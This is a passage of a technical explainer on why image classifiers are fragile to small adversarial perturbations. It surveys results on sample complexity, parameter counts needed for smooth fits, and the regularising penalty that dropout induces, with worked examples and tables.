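None of these theorems covers neural networks. A ReLU unit applies the same weighted sum across the whole space, so one training image can change labels far from it. Bengio and colleagues note that a rapidly varying function can be easy to learn under a different assumption. For example, a very short program can compute parity, so a learner that favoured short programs would need few examples of it. The high accuracy of neural networks on new photographs is good evidence that they too use more than local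 constancy. But an assumption strong enough to determine labels far from the training examples can get them wrong, with no examples there to correct the mistake.

### If images fill only a thin part of the space

The main objection to the count of cells is that photographs occupy a tiny part of pixel space. According to the manifold hypothesis, they lie on or near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than a photograph has pixels. Bengio and colleagues accept this point for nearest-neighbour methods. These methods use only the distances between close neighbours, which are nearly the same as distances along the surface, so the surface's dimension determines how many examples the methods need.

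Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, cite estimates of slightly more than 10 dimensions for MNIST and about 40 for ImageNet, but caution that these may not suit every purpose. The table applies the same halving of each dimension to several numbers of dimensions. The 20 for CIFAR-10 is only an illustration.

| Dataset and assumed dimension | Cells | Training images | Images per cell |
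|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 10 | 1,024 | 60,000 | 59 |
| CIFAR-10, 20 | 1,048,576 | 50,000 | 0.05 |
| ImageNet, 40 | about $10^{12}$ | about 1.2 million | about $10^{-6}$ |
| CIFAR-10, all 3,072 | about $10^{925}$ | 50,000 | about $10^{-920}$ |

The objection works well for handwritten digits, where every cell could contain dozens of examples, but it is weaker for photographs. At 20 dimensions, at least 95% of the cells are still empty. Dividing each dimension more finely also quickly removes the advantage of having few dimensions. Cutting each of ten dimensions into four parts again gives about a million cells.

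A low dimension also leaves the labels off the surface unconstrained. Take a single linear score $w\cdot x$ and suppose that all the training images lie in a flat 20-dimensional subspace. Let $u$ be any vector perpendicular to that subspace. Then

$$(w+u)\cdot x_i=w\cdot x_i$$

for every training image, so adding $u$ to the weights leaves the training loss unchanged. There are 3,052 independent directions of this kind. Gradient descent does not choose between them either, because the gradient with respect to $w$ is a weighted sum of training images and has no component along $u$. The perpendicular part of the weights keeps its random starting value, and a small change to an image along that part can move the score considerably. Weight decay would shrink it towards zero, although the labels give no reason to do so.

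The example shows that a classifier can label every photograph correctly and still label inputs a short distance away arbitrarily. It does not measure how large this effect is in practice, because real images lie near a curved surface and real networks are not linear. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) uses the term perceptual manifold for the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a class with high confidence. Labelling photographs correctly does not guarantee that this set is as thin as the set of photographs.

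Some researchers have argued that high-dimensional geometry makes this fragility unavoidable. They reason, as Zhao describes, that even a small set of misclassified points on a high-dimensional sphere can lie close to many correctly classified ones. But photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere, and their structure may let a classifier avoid this problem. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, object that the limits in one such argument also apply to the human visual system, so the argument cannot explain why people easily recognise images that fool a classifier.

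### A smooth and accurate classifier exists

Yang and colleagues proved in 2020, using the distance-based scores described earlier, that if any two images from different classes are at least $2r$ apart, some smooth classifier gives the correct label everywhere within $r$ of every image.

They also checked the condition on four datasets. All distances below are maximum distances. The training-set figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few duplicate or very noisy images.

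| Dataset | Closest test and training images with different labels | Closest training images with different labels | Usual perturbation limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

Every distance is more than twice the perturbation limit, as the theorem requires. SVHN comes closest to failing, at 0.094 against a required 0.062. The measurements cover only the images in the datasets, not every image the classes could produce, but they make it hard to argue that overlapping classes prevent a classifier from being both robust and accurate on these benchmarks.

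The construction needs the distance to the nearest of all possible images of each class, and nobody has all those images. A version built from the training set would label a new photograph of a frog "truck" if the nearest training image showed a truck. Yang and colleagues leave open how to train a network that approximates the ideal classifier. The three training methods that gave the most robust networks in their experiments also left large gaps between training and test accuracy. The theorem guarantees that at least one of the many functions that fit the training images is good, but the training labels do not identify it.

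### How many examples robustness needs

Schmidt and colleagues asked how many examples it takes to find a robust classifier compared with an ordinary accurate one. Their model has two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. An input is $x=y\theta^*+\sigma z$, where $\theta^*$ is a fixed vector of length $\sqrt d$ and $z$ is standard Gaussian noise in $d$ dimensions. A typical coordinate of $\theta^*$ has size 1, and the noise level is $\sigma=c\,d^{1/4}$ for a small constant $c$, so in high dimensions the noise in any single coordinate is larger than the signal.

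One example is nevertheless enough for an ordinary classifier. Take the weights $w=y_1x_1=\theta^*+\sigma z_1$ and label new inputs by the sign of $w\cdot x$. For a new example with noise $z$ (counted with the sign of its label),

$$w\cdot(yx)=\lVert\theta^*\rVert^2+\sigma\,\theta^*\!\cdot(z_1+z)+\sigma^2 z_1\!\cdot z.$$

The signal, $\lVert\theta^*\rVert^2$, equals $d$. The last term is typically about $\sigma^2\sqrt d=c^2d$, which is smaller than the signal when $c$ is small, and the middle term is smaller still. The errors in the separate coordinates mostly cancel, and the classifier is wrong at most 1% of the time.

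An attacker who can change each coordinate by $\varepsilon$ prevents the cancellation by matching every change to the sign of the corresponding weight. This lowers the result by $\varepsilon\sum_j|w_j|$, or roughly $\varepsilon\sigma d$ when $w$ comes from one example. This reduction exceeds the signal once $\varepsilon$ is larger than about $1/\sigma$. Averaging $n$ examples reduces the noise in the weights to $\sigma/\sqrt n$, so the attack fails only when $n$ is larger than about $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$, which is proportional to $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$. Schmidt and colleagues prove that this many examples suffice, up to a constant, for $\varepsilon$ up to 1/4. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, the number of extra examples needed for robustness therefore grows as $\sqrt d$.

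They also prove that no other algorithm does much better. If $\theta^*$ is random and $n$ is below a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of almost 1/2, no better than always giving the same answer. The $n$ examples provide an estimate of the centre of each class, and with so few examples every coordinate of that estimate is smaller than $\varepsilon$. The attacker can therefore subtract the estimate from the inputs, which makes the two classes look the same to anyone who has only those examples. The same change works against every algorithm, which may help explain why adversarial examples made for one network often cause errors in another.

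In the second model of Schmidt and colleagues, every coordinate is either $+1$ or $-1$ and agrees with $y\theta^*$ slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to the nearer of $+1$ and $-1$ undoes any change smaller than 1, and can learn from a single example. The right built-in assumption can therefore replace a large amount of data. Adding a similar thresholding layer to a network greatly reduced the number of examples it needed on MNIST, where images are almost entirely black and white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

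The gap also appeared in their 2018 experiments on real images. An adversarially trained network for CIFAR-10 fitted the training images almost perfectly even under attack, but its accuracy on test images was 87% without an attack and 47% under attack. On subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, robust networks needed far more training images than ordinary ones to reach the same accuracy. The difference was clearest on SVHN, whose full version has over 600,000 training images. Ordinary accuracy levelled off there well before robust accuracy did.

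Much of the extra information can come from unlabelled data. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits the robust error into a part for accuracy and a part for stability under small changes. Checking whether a prediction stays the same requires no label, so unlabelled images can be used to train for stability. Training this way improved robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10. However, *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites a proof that a larger training set can widen the difference between robust and ordinary models.

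Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, prove that requiring robustness increases the number of examples needed in the worst case over all data distributions by at most a constant factor, which seems at first to contradict Schmidt and colleagues. Their bound depends on the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. When some classifier in the family is perfectly robust, a number of examples proportional to the VC dimension divided by the permitted error is enough. Their method trains a robust classifier on every subset of the examples and takes a majority vote. With 50,000 images there are $2^{50000}$ subsets, so the result limits the number of examples needed but not the computation.

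The two results are compatible. For linear classifiers in $d$ dimensions, the VC dimension is about $d$, so the number of examples needed in the worst case grows with $d$ even without an attacker. In the much easier Gaussian model, one example is enough for ordinary accuracy and robustness requires about $\sqrt d$, which is still fewer than in the worst case. Hanneke and Shaeiri themselves note the extra examples that robustness requires for specific distributions and the large gaps seen in practice. *Does Order Matter* (2026) also cites work in which guarantees for robust learning get worse with dimension unless the data have additional structure.

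### How many parameters smoothness needs

Bubeck and Sellke showed that the size of the network also limits how smoothly it can fit its examples. For $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions and a model with $p$ adjustable values, their theorem gives, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors,

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \gtrsim\ \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

It applies to functions with one numerical output and squared error, under four conditions:

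- The adjustable values have a limited size, and a small change to them changes the output by at most a proportionate amount.
- The inputs come from a distribution with a property called isoperimetry, or from a mixture of such distributions. On nearly all inputs from such a distribution, a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ stays within a small multiple of $L/\sqrt d$ of its average.
- The labels contain noise of variance $\sigma^2$ that the inputs cannot predict.
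- The average squared error on the training set is at least $\epsilon$ below $\sigma^2$, which means that the model has memorised some of the noise.

The proof idea is easiest to see with random labels of $+1$ and $-1$. A fixed smooth function stays close to its average on almost all inputs, so it cannot be near $+1$ on many inputs and near $-1$ on many others. The probability that it fits all $n$ examples is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ adjustable values can represent roughly $e^{p}$ noticeably different functions, again ignoring logarithms, so one of them is likely to fit only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$. Solving for $L$ gives the bound.

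If inputs are scaled to a typical length of 1, a model with as many adjustable values as examples must have a Lipschitz constant of order $\sqrt d$, or about 55 for CIFAR-10. Keeping the constant moderate takes about $nd$ adjustable values, or 154 million. That many are also enough when the examples are well separated. Bubeck and Sellke show this by placing a smooth bump of the right height on each training point, which means storing $n(d+1)$ numbers. Their function fits every example and is smooth everywhere, but it returns zero for any input at least 1 away from every example. The construction of Yang and colleagues also has to store every image.

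Benchmarks meet these conditions only loosely. People agree on the label of most CIFAR-10 images, so there is little noise in the strict sense. Bubeck and Sellke suggest treating the error of good ordinary models as the noise and replacing the number of pixels with a smaller effective dimension. In a comparison they call highly speculative, they estimate that a robust network for MNIST needs between $10^6$ and $10^7$ parameters. Robust networks that worked well in earlier experiments had between $2\times10^5$ and $3\times10^6$. For ImageNet they estimated $10^{10}$ to $10^{11}$, while robust networks in 2021 had $10^8$ to $10^9$. The agreement on MNIST is encouraging but rough, since the effective dimension in that calculation could be anywhere from 15 to 150.

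The Lipschitz constant is also an awkward measure for classifiers, because rescaling the scores changes it without moving the decision boundary. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) instead use the average distance from an input to the boundary. They study finite families of classifiers, with $p$ the logarithm of the number of classifiers in the family. Under mild regularity conditions and with $p$ at least $n$, they prove that if a classifier fits its training data better than the best achievable error rate, its average distance is at most of order $\sqrt{p/(nd)}$. When $p=n$, this bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt d$, and keeping the distance from shrinking with dimension again requires $p$ to be about $nd$. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider networks had larger average distances.

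Two other papers relax the conditions of the original theorem. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) removes the limit on the size of the weights for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU or similar units, but its bound is weaker by one logarithmic factor. The limit is necessary in general, because Bubeck and Sellke found three-layer networks with very large weights that violate the bound. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) extends the theorem to less strongly concentrated inputs, mixtures whose components differ, several outputs and dependent examples. The extension to several outputs brings the theorem closer to classifiers with one score per class, although it still uses squared error.

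The factor $d$ still requires some condition on the inputs. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the isoperimetry assumption, and Peter reports that its bounds for arbitrary bounded data are of order $\sqrt{n/p}$ and $n^{1/d}$. With 50,000 examples, $n^{1/d}$ is about 1.7 in 20 dimensions and 1.004 in 3,072, so this bound rules out almost nothing. Peter also cites 2023 results in which a simple type of network stays sensitive to small changes however many parameters it has, so size may be necessary for a smooth fit but does not ensure one.

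The theorem also predicts that a network of fixed size must learn a steeper function when it is trained on more examples. Khromov and Singh measured this in 2023 on MNIST1D, a small artificial dataset whose inputs have 40 values. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 256 units on 100, 500, 1,000 and 4,000 examples, four times each. The lower bound on the Lipschitz constant grew roughly as $n^{0.37}$, where $n$ is the number of examples, the average Jacobian norm as $n^{0.36}$ and the upper bound as $n^{0.53}$. Going from 100 to 4,000 examples raised the lower bound about fourfold, whereas growth in proportion to $\sqrt n$ would have raised it more than sixfold. However, the theorem does not strictly apply to these networks, because they used cross-entropy loss.

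So having few samples doesn't make a classifier rough. With 100 examples, the network had little to fit and its scores changed slowly. Each additional example could require another bend in the decision boundary. Part of the increase may also come from larger scores rather than a boundary closer to the images.

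## What dropout penalises

Many functions fit the same training images, and a regulariser matters mainly because it affects which one training finds. Dropout does this by adding noise inside the network. Averaged over the noise, the training loss equals the ordinary loss plus a penalty, which has an exact formula in simple models and a good approximation in deep ones. The penalty is small if the network's output changes little when some of its units are dropped.

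### The algorithm

Dropout with rate $q$ changes an ordinary training step as follows:

1. For every image in the batch, draw a fresh random mask. The mask has one entry $m_j$ for each unit in the layer, equal to 0 with probability $q$ and to 1 otherwise.
2. Multiply the output of each unit by $m_j/(1-q)$. At $q=0.5$, about half the units fall silent and the others double their output.
3. Compute the scores and the loss from these altered outputs.
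4. Compute the slope of the loss for every weight, average the slopes over the batch and update the weights. The weights of a silent unit receive no update from that image.

After training, every unit stays on and the scaling stops. In 2012, Hinton and colleagues instead left the surviving units unscaled during training and halved the units' outgoing weights at test time.

"Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors" tested dropout on MNIST, where the best published result for a standard network was then 160 errors on 10,000 test images. Randomly dropping half the hidden units during training reduced this to about 130, and also dropping a fifth of the pixels reduced it to about 110. These networks also had a cap on the length of each hidden unit's incoming weight vector, so dropout was not the only difference.

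In *Dropout*, Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) compared dropout with a cap on the norm of each unit's incoming weights, using a single architecture. The test error on MNIST was 1.62% with weight decay, 1.35% with the cap alone, 1.25% with dropout and weight decay, and 1.05% with dropout and the cap. The cap accounts for a good part of the improvement. It also directly limits how steeply a unit responds to its inputs, which dropout does not.

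### Co-adaptation and averaging

Hinton and colleagues gave two reasons why dropout should help. The better known reason is that it prevents co-adaptation, in which a hidden unit is useful only because certain other units correct its mistakes. Such a combination can fit the training images very closely and then fail on new ones. Dropout penalises this reliance, so a unit has to be useful alongside many different sets of other units. Srivastava and colleagues compare this to conspiracies, where ten plots of five people each are more likely to cause havoc than one plot that needs fifty people to play their parts. As evidence, Hinton and colleagues show that the first-layer features of an MNIST network resembled pen strokes with dropout and were hard to interpret without it.

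The other reason is averaging. A network with $n$ hidden units contains $2^n$ thinned networks, one for each mask, all sharing the same weights. Each training step improves a few of them, and the full network then serves as an average of them all. With one hidden layer, a softmax and $q=0.5$, the full network's probabilities are exactly the geometric means of the thinned networks' probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1. This is because the scores depend linearly on the mask, so the full network's scores are the averages of the thinned networks' scores, and the logarithm of a softmax probability is a score minus a term common to all classes.

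In deeper networks the averaging is only approximate. Srivastava and colleagues checked the approximation on MNIST by averaging the predictions of randomly thinned networks for each test image. They needed about 50 thinned networks to match the error of the single full network, and using more gave an improvement too small to distinguish from chance.

Neither argument guarantees that dropout helps when examples are very scarce. Srivastava and colleagues trained one large architecture on random subsets of MNIST and found no improvement from dropout with 100 or 500 images, because the network could memorise that few images despite the noise. The benefit grew with more images, then shrank once overfitting became less of a problem.

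### The exact penalty in a linear model

The penalty is easiest to derive for a model that predicts a number $y$ by a weighted sum of its inputs, $w\cdot x$, with dropout on the inputs. Its prediction under a random mask is

$$\hat y=\sum_i w_i x_i\,\frac{m_i}{1-q}.$$

The average of $\hat y$ over the masks is $w\cdot x$. Each $m_i$ has variance $q(1-q)$, so each factor $m_i/(1-q)$ has variance $q/(1-q)$. An average squared error is always the squared error of the average prediction plus the variance of the prediction, which gives

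$$\mathbb{E}\,(y-\hat y)^2=(y-w\cdot x)^2+\frac{q}{1-q}\sum_i w_i^2x_i^2.$$

Training with dropout therefore minimises the ordinary squared error plus a penalty on the squared weights. Weight decay multiplies every squared weight by the same coefficient, whereas here the coefficient for $w_i$ depends on how large the input $x_i$ is in the training data.

When $q=0.5$, $q/(1-q)=1$. For a single training example $x=(1,1)$ with $y=2$, the weights $(2,0)$ and $(1,1)$ both predict $y$ perfectly without dropout, but their penalties are 4 and 2. These penalties equal the average squared error over the dropout masks. With weights $(2,0)$, the prediction is 0 or 4, so the squared error is always 4. With $(1,1)$, half of the masks keep exactly one input and give the correct answer of 2. The other half keep both inputs or neither and give 4 or 0, so the average squared error is 2.

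Dropout favours the weights $(1,1)$ over a single weight of 2, and how much smoother this makes the model depends on how distance is measured. The Euclidean Lipschitz constant is the length of the weight vector, which falls from 2 to 1.41. For the maximum distance, the constant is the sum of the absolute weights, which is 2 in both cases, so an attacker who can change each input by up to 0.1 can move either model's prediction by up to 0.2. The difference between the two measures grows with the number of inputs. If 3,072 inputs all equal 1, replacing one weight of 2 with 3,072 equal weights that sum to 2 divides the penalty by 3,072 and the Euclidean constant by about 55, but leaves the constant for the maximum distance at 2.

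The weights $(11,-9)$ also predict 2, but with a penalty of 202. If $x_1=x_2$ in every training example, $(11,-9)$ and $(1,1)$ have the same ordinary loss, because their difference, $(10,-10)$, is perpendicular to every training input. Input dropout favours $(1,1)$, as weight decay would, so it can determine some of the weights that the training labels leave undetermined.

Dropout penalises the weights of small inputs very little. Suppose the training input is $x=(1,\,0.01)$. A weight of 10 on $x_2$ adds $10^2\times0.01^2=0.01$ to the penalty, the same as a weight of 0.1 on $x_1$. Under weight decay, the penalty for the larger weight would be 10,000 times as large. Both weights contribute 0.1 to the prediction, so dropping either input changes it by the same amount. But if $x_2$ rises by 0.031, the usual limit on adversarial changes for CIFAR-10, the prediction moves by 0.31, about three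 times what $x_2$ originally contributed.

Dropout's penalty depends on the size of an input. A pixel near the corner of MNIST images is almost always black, with a value of zero, so dropout barely penalises a classifier whose score changes steeply with that pixel. A pixel fixed at 0.5 in every image would still incur the penalty, even though it never varies. Once each input has been shifted to average zero, its size measures its variation.

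### Confident predictions

Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy loss, and this changes the penalty. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, studied a linear classifier with two classes, which converts a weighted sum into a probability $p_i$ for each training example $i$. Expanding the loss to second order, they found a penalty of about

$$\frac12\,\frac{q}{1-q}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\sum_j x_{ij}^2w_j^2.$$

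The formula does not use the labels. The new factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ is 0.25 when the classifier gives each class a probability of 0.5 and about 0.02 when it gives one class a probability of 0.98, so the penalty on large weights is more than 12 times smaller for the confident prediction.

Dropout's penalty favours features that are rare but informative. Such a feature adds nothing to the penalty on examples where it is absent, and little on those where it makes the prediction confident. Wager and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 50 useful features, each present 4% of the time, and 1,000 useless ones that were always present. After training on 75 examples, the classifier trained with dropout was correct on 73% of the test examples that had a useful feature, compared with 66% for weight decay. Over all test examples, the difference was smaller, at 55% compared with 53%.

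In some cases the penalty does not stop the weights from growing at all. Take a single input $x=1$ with weight $w$ and $q=0.5$. Averaging over the two masks gives an exact penalty of

$$\tfrac12\log2+\tfrac12\log(1+e^{2w})-\log(1+e^{w}),$$

which never exceeds 0.35, however large $w$ becomes. If every such example has the positive label, the average loss under dropout keeps falling as $w$ grows, so training will keep raising it. The outcome is different for two inputs that work against each other. With $x=(1,1)$ and weights $(2w,-w)$, the penalty grows in proportion to $w$, because losing the first input reverses the prediction. Helmbold and Long (2014), in *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout*, work out in general when the penalty for a linear classifier grows without limit and when it stays bounded.

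### One hidden layer

Dropout on hidden units leads to a similar formula. Arora, Bartlett and colleagues (2020), in *Dropout*, derive the exact penalty for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and squared loss:

$$\frac{q}{1-q}\sum_j\lVert u_j\rVert^2\,\hat a_j^2.$$

Here $u_j$ is the list of outgoing weights of unit $j$, and $\hat a_j^2$ is the average of its squared output over the training examples. The derivation is the same as for the linear model, with hidden outputs in place of inputs.

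The formula gives co-adaptation a precise meaning. Arora and colleagues define the flow through a unit as $|u_j|\hat a_j$, its typical contribution to the output. Their measure of how evenly the flow is spread across a layer of $d_1$ units is 1 when all units contribute equally and $1/\sqrt{d_1}$ when only one does. In the earlier example with two inputs, the weights $(2,0)$ would score 0.71 and $(1,1)$ would score 1. In networks they trained to tell the digits 4 and 7 apart, higher dropout rates gave a more even spread and a smaller gap between training and test error. A given rate had less effect in wider layers, and training without dropout also spread the flow to some extent.

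The penalty does not limit the size of the weights. Scaling a ReLU unit's incoming weights up and its outgoing weights down by the same factor changes neither the function nor the penalty. Arora and colleagues also prove that for any length, there is a distribution of inputs and a one-unit network whose weight vector exceeds that length while the penalty is at most 1. The unit can be very steep if it responds weakly or rarely to the data. A unit that stays off for every training image adds nothing to the penalty, however sharply it would respond to other images.

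### The penalty in a deep network

Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020), in *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, extend the calculation to deep networks. Let $h$ be the outputs of one hidden layer for a given image, and let $\ell(h)$ be the loss that the remaining layers produce from them. Dropout adds to each $h_k$ a random change $\delta_k$, equal to $-h_k$ with probability $q$ and to $\frac{q}{1-q}h_k$ otherwise. The change averages zero and has variance $\frac{q}{1-q}h_k^2$. (The paper prints $q/(q-1)$ in places, which would make the variance negative.) To second order, the loss becomes

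$$\ell(h+\delta)\approx\ell(h)+\sum_k\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial h_k}\delta_k+\frac12\sum_{k,l}\frac{\partial^2\ell}{\partial h_k\,\partial h_l}\delta_k\delta_l.$$

The first-order terms average zero. So do the products $\delta_k\delta_l$ of two different units, because the mask entries are independent. Only the squares remain:

$$\frac12\,\frac{q}{1-q}\sum_k h_k^2\,\frac{\partial^2\ell}{\partial h_k^2}.$$

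The second derivative of the loss has one part from the curvature of the loss as a function of the scores and another from the curvature of the scores as a function of $h$. Wei and colleagues drop the part from the scores. In a ReLU network that part is zero anyway, except at the edges between the flat facets. The approximate penalty is then

$$R\approx\frac12\,\frac{q}{1-q}\sum_k h_k^2\;J_k^{\top}HJ_k.$$

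$J_k$ is the column of the hidden-layer Jacobian that gives how fast each class's score changes with $h_k$, the output of unit $k$. To first order, $h_kJ_k$ is therefore the unit's contribution to the scores, which is lost when the unit is dropped. $H$ is the loss Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the scores. For cross-entropy it equals $\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}$, where $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities.

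With this $H$, $v^{\top}Hv$ is the variance of $v_c$ when class $c$ is drawn with probability $p_c$. The penalty therefore sums, over the units, how much each unit's contribution varies across the classes to which the network gives appreciable probability. A unit that raises all the scores equally adds no penalty, since this leaves the softmax output unchanged. If several layers use dropout, their penalties add up.

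Dropout's penalty can fall even as the classifier becomes less smooth. In the earlier picture, the scores were 4 for dog, 2 for cat and 0 for truck. If one hidden unit contributes 1 to the dog score and nothing to the others, the formula gives a penalty of 0.058 for this unit at $q=0.5$. The exact value, found by averaging the loss over the unit's two states, is 0.059. Doubling every score, so that the unit contributes 2 out of 8, doubles the Lipschitz constant but lowers the penalty to 0.036 by the formula and 0.047 exactly.

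If the scores keep growing in the same proportions, the penalty approaches zero, because dog still scores highest when the unit is dropped. If dropping the unit made cat score highest, the penalty would grow with the scores. With cross-entropy loss, dropout therefore penalises a label that depends on individual units much more than it penalises steep scores.

### The penalty and the gradient noise

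Dropout also affects training in a way that averaging over masks leaves out. Each step uses one random mask per example, so the weight updates fluctuate around their average. Wei and colleagues call the penalty dropout's explicit effect and the influence of these fluctuations its implicit effect.

Averaging the loss over $k$ masks per example at each step separates the effect of the penalty from that of the noise in the updates. It leaves the expected loss unchanged but divides the variance of the dropout noise by $k$. If only the penalty mattered, changing $k$ would make no difference. In networks trained to predict the next word, performance fell markedly as $k$ grew. Adding artificial noise with the same covariance as the noise removed by averaging restored performance.

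They then replaced dropout altogether. The table gives results on Penn Treebank, a collection of about 888,000 words and other text units. Perplexity is the exponential of the average cross-entropy loss, so a perplexity of 80 means the network is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 80 words.

| Training method | Best validation perplexity |
|---|---|
| Weight decay | 112.04 |
| Penalty with $H$ replaced by the identity matrix | 108.76 |
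| Derived penalty | 84.52 |
| Ordinary dropout | 73.76 |
| Derived penalty and derived gradient noise | 72.99 |

The derived penalty gives most of dropout's improvement over weight decay, and combining it with noise derived from the first-order terms slightly outperforms dropout. This is strong evidence that the approximation captures what dropout does in these networks. Replacing $H$ with the identity matrix penalises the sensitivity of every score equally, whatever the predicted probabilities. This version is the closest of the five to a plain smoothness penalty on the scores, and it worked hardly better than weight decay.

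How much the gradient noise matters depends on the amount of data. On WikiText-103, which has about 103 million tokens, a larger network reached a perplexity of 23.39 with one mask per example and 23.14 with four, so reducing the noise did no harm. The derived penalty alone reached 24.12, compared with 29.45 without regularisation. On a fifth of the data, going from one mask to four raised the perplexity from 46.05 to 47.40. A penalty alone may therefore be a poor substitute for dropout when examples are few. All these experiments used text, which has very many classes, and the weighting by $H$ could matter less for a classifier with ten classes.

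Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, tested whether dropout acts like plain weight decay in networks trained on MNIST images. A network trained with dropout does not end at a minimum of the ordinary loss, so a penalty equivalent to dropout would have to cancel the gradient that remains there. The best-fitting weight decay cancelled only a small part of it. Networks retrained with that weight decay in place of dropout also did not match the original test performance.

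*Explicit Dropout* (Agrawal, Oleksiienko and Iosifidis, 2026) derives penalties for vision transformers from how a dropout mask changes the outputs of individual layers. On CIFAR-10, the best version reached 86.38% accuracy, compared with 85.45% for the best form of ordinary dropout. On CIFAR-100, which has similar images in 100 classes, it reached 56.81%, compared with 59.11%. With standard deviations of 0.4 to 2.8 points over five runs, neither difference is conclusive. The penalties omit both the loss Hessian and the gradient noise, and the results of Wei and colleagues suggest that either omission could explain the weaker result on CIFAR-100.

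### Condensation and flat minima

The penalty also affects which features the hidden units learn. In *Implicit Regularization of Dropout*, Zhang and Xu (2022) studied dropout in the last hidden layer with squared loss. Their main term, $R_1$, equals Arora and colleagues' penalty up to a constant factor, although Zhang and Xu call it implicit. A second term, $R_2$, is proportional to the learning rate and penalises steep slopes of the dropout loss with respect to the weights. They trained networks on the first 1,000 MNIST images with a small learning rate, which makes $R_2$ negligible. Dropout and $R_1$ gave similar test accuracies of over 88%, compared with 79% when neither was used.

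Zhang and Xu argue that $R_1$ causes condensation, in which the incoming weight vectors of many hidden units line up in a few directions. Suppose the outputs of two units must add up to 2 on each of two training examples. If each unit produces the full output on one example and nothing on the other, their outputs are $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$, and the total penalty is $4+4=8$. If both produce $(1,1)$, the penalty is $2+2=4$. Any part of one unit's output that another has to cancel or complete adds to the penalty, so the penalty is lowest when the units respond alike.

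This happened in Zhang and Xu's experiments, where a network with 1,000 hidden units and a single input fitted a handful of points with and without dropout. Without dropout, the weights stayed near their random starting values and the fitted curve oscillated between the points. With dropout, the weights condensed and the curve oscillated much less. Ordinary gradient noise from tiny batches did not have this effect. Zhang and Xu also prove that, for ReLU networks with one input and a perfect fit, $R_1$ can always be lowered if the curve switches between bending upwards and bending downwards more often than the data require. This proof is the most direct theoretical link between dropout and a smoother function of the input, but it applies to a single input, where training points leave far less room between them than photographs do.

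In their experiments, dropout also led to flatter minima, measured by moving the weights in a random direction. They prove that once a network with one hidden layer fits its data, descending the gradient of $R_1$ reduces the average squared slope of the output with respect to the weights. This result also concerns changes to the weights rather than the image.

Mori and Mignacco (2025), in *Analytic theory of dropout regularization*, base their account of dropout on noisy labels. A small fixed network, the teacher, labels random inputs, with some noise added to the labels, and a larger student network learns from them. In the limit of high dimension, a set of differential equations describes the student's progress exactly.

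In the simplest case, the teacher has one hidden unit and the student has two. Each student unit learns a mixture of the teacher's weights and random error. If both units are always on, they train on the same examples and develop much the same error, which adds up in the output. Dropout often trains them separately, so their errors differ and partly cancel. It also slows each unit's learning of the teacher's weights, but at $q=0.32$ the benefit outweighed the slower learning.

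The best dropout rate was close to zero for noiseless labels and rose with label noise. Too much dropout prevented student units from specialising on different teacher units, so they all stayed alike. For photographs whose labels people agree on, the theory would imply little dropout. However, the student is trained on a new example at every step, so the theory leaves out the memorisation of a small training set, which dropout was originally meant to prevent.

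### Missing units and changed inputs

These formulas all describe stability to missing units, not to changed inputs. A small change $\Delta x$ to an image changes the hidden outputs $h$ by $\frac{\partial h}{\partial x}\Delta x$ and the scores by $J\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial x}\Delta x$. The penalty for dropout on the hidden outputs contains $J$ and $h$, but not $\frac{\partial h}{\partial x}$, the rate at which the hidden outputs change with the image.

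In a simple example, two hidden units receive a single input $x$. The first computes $\max(0,\,0.1x)$ and the second computes $\max(0,\,100x-99.9)$. At a training input of $x=1$ both return 0.1, so with equal outgoing weights they incur the same penalty. If $x$ rises by 0.031, the first unit's output rises by 0.0031 and the second's by 3.1. Training inputs slightly above 1 would give the second unit a large penalty, but a small training set may contain none.

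The penalty can also fall without any change to the function. Replacing one hidden unit with ten identical copies, each with a tenth of the original outgoing weight, leaves the network's scores the same for every image, but in the formula of Arora and colleagues the copies' combined penalty is a tenth of the original unit's. Srivastava and colleagues argued that copying is a poor defence against dropout, just as repeating a message is an inefficient way to send it over a noisy line. The condensed networks of Zhang and Xu nevertheless contain many units that do nearly the same thing.

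Dropping pixels brings the input Jacobian into the penalty, because Wei and colleagues' formula then applies with $x$ in place of $h$. In the example, dropping the input at $q=0.5$ would switch the steep unit's output between 0 and 100.1, making the penalty enormous. But the penalty still weights each pixel's sensitivity by the pixel's squared value, so sensitivity to dark pixels adds almost nothing to it. The masks are also random, whereas an attacker chooses the signs of the changes so that their effects add up.

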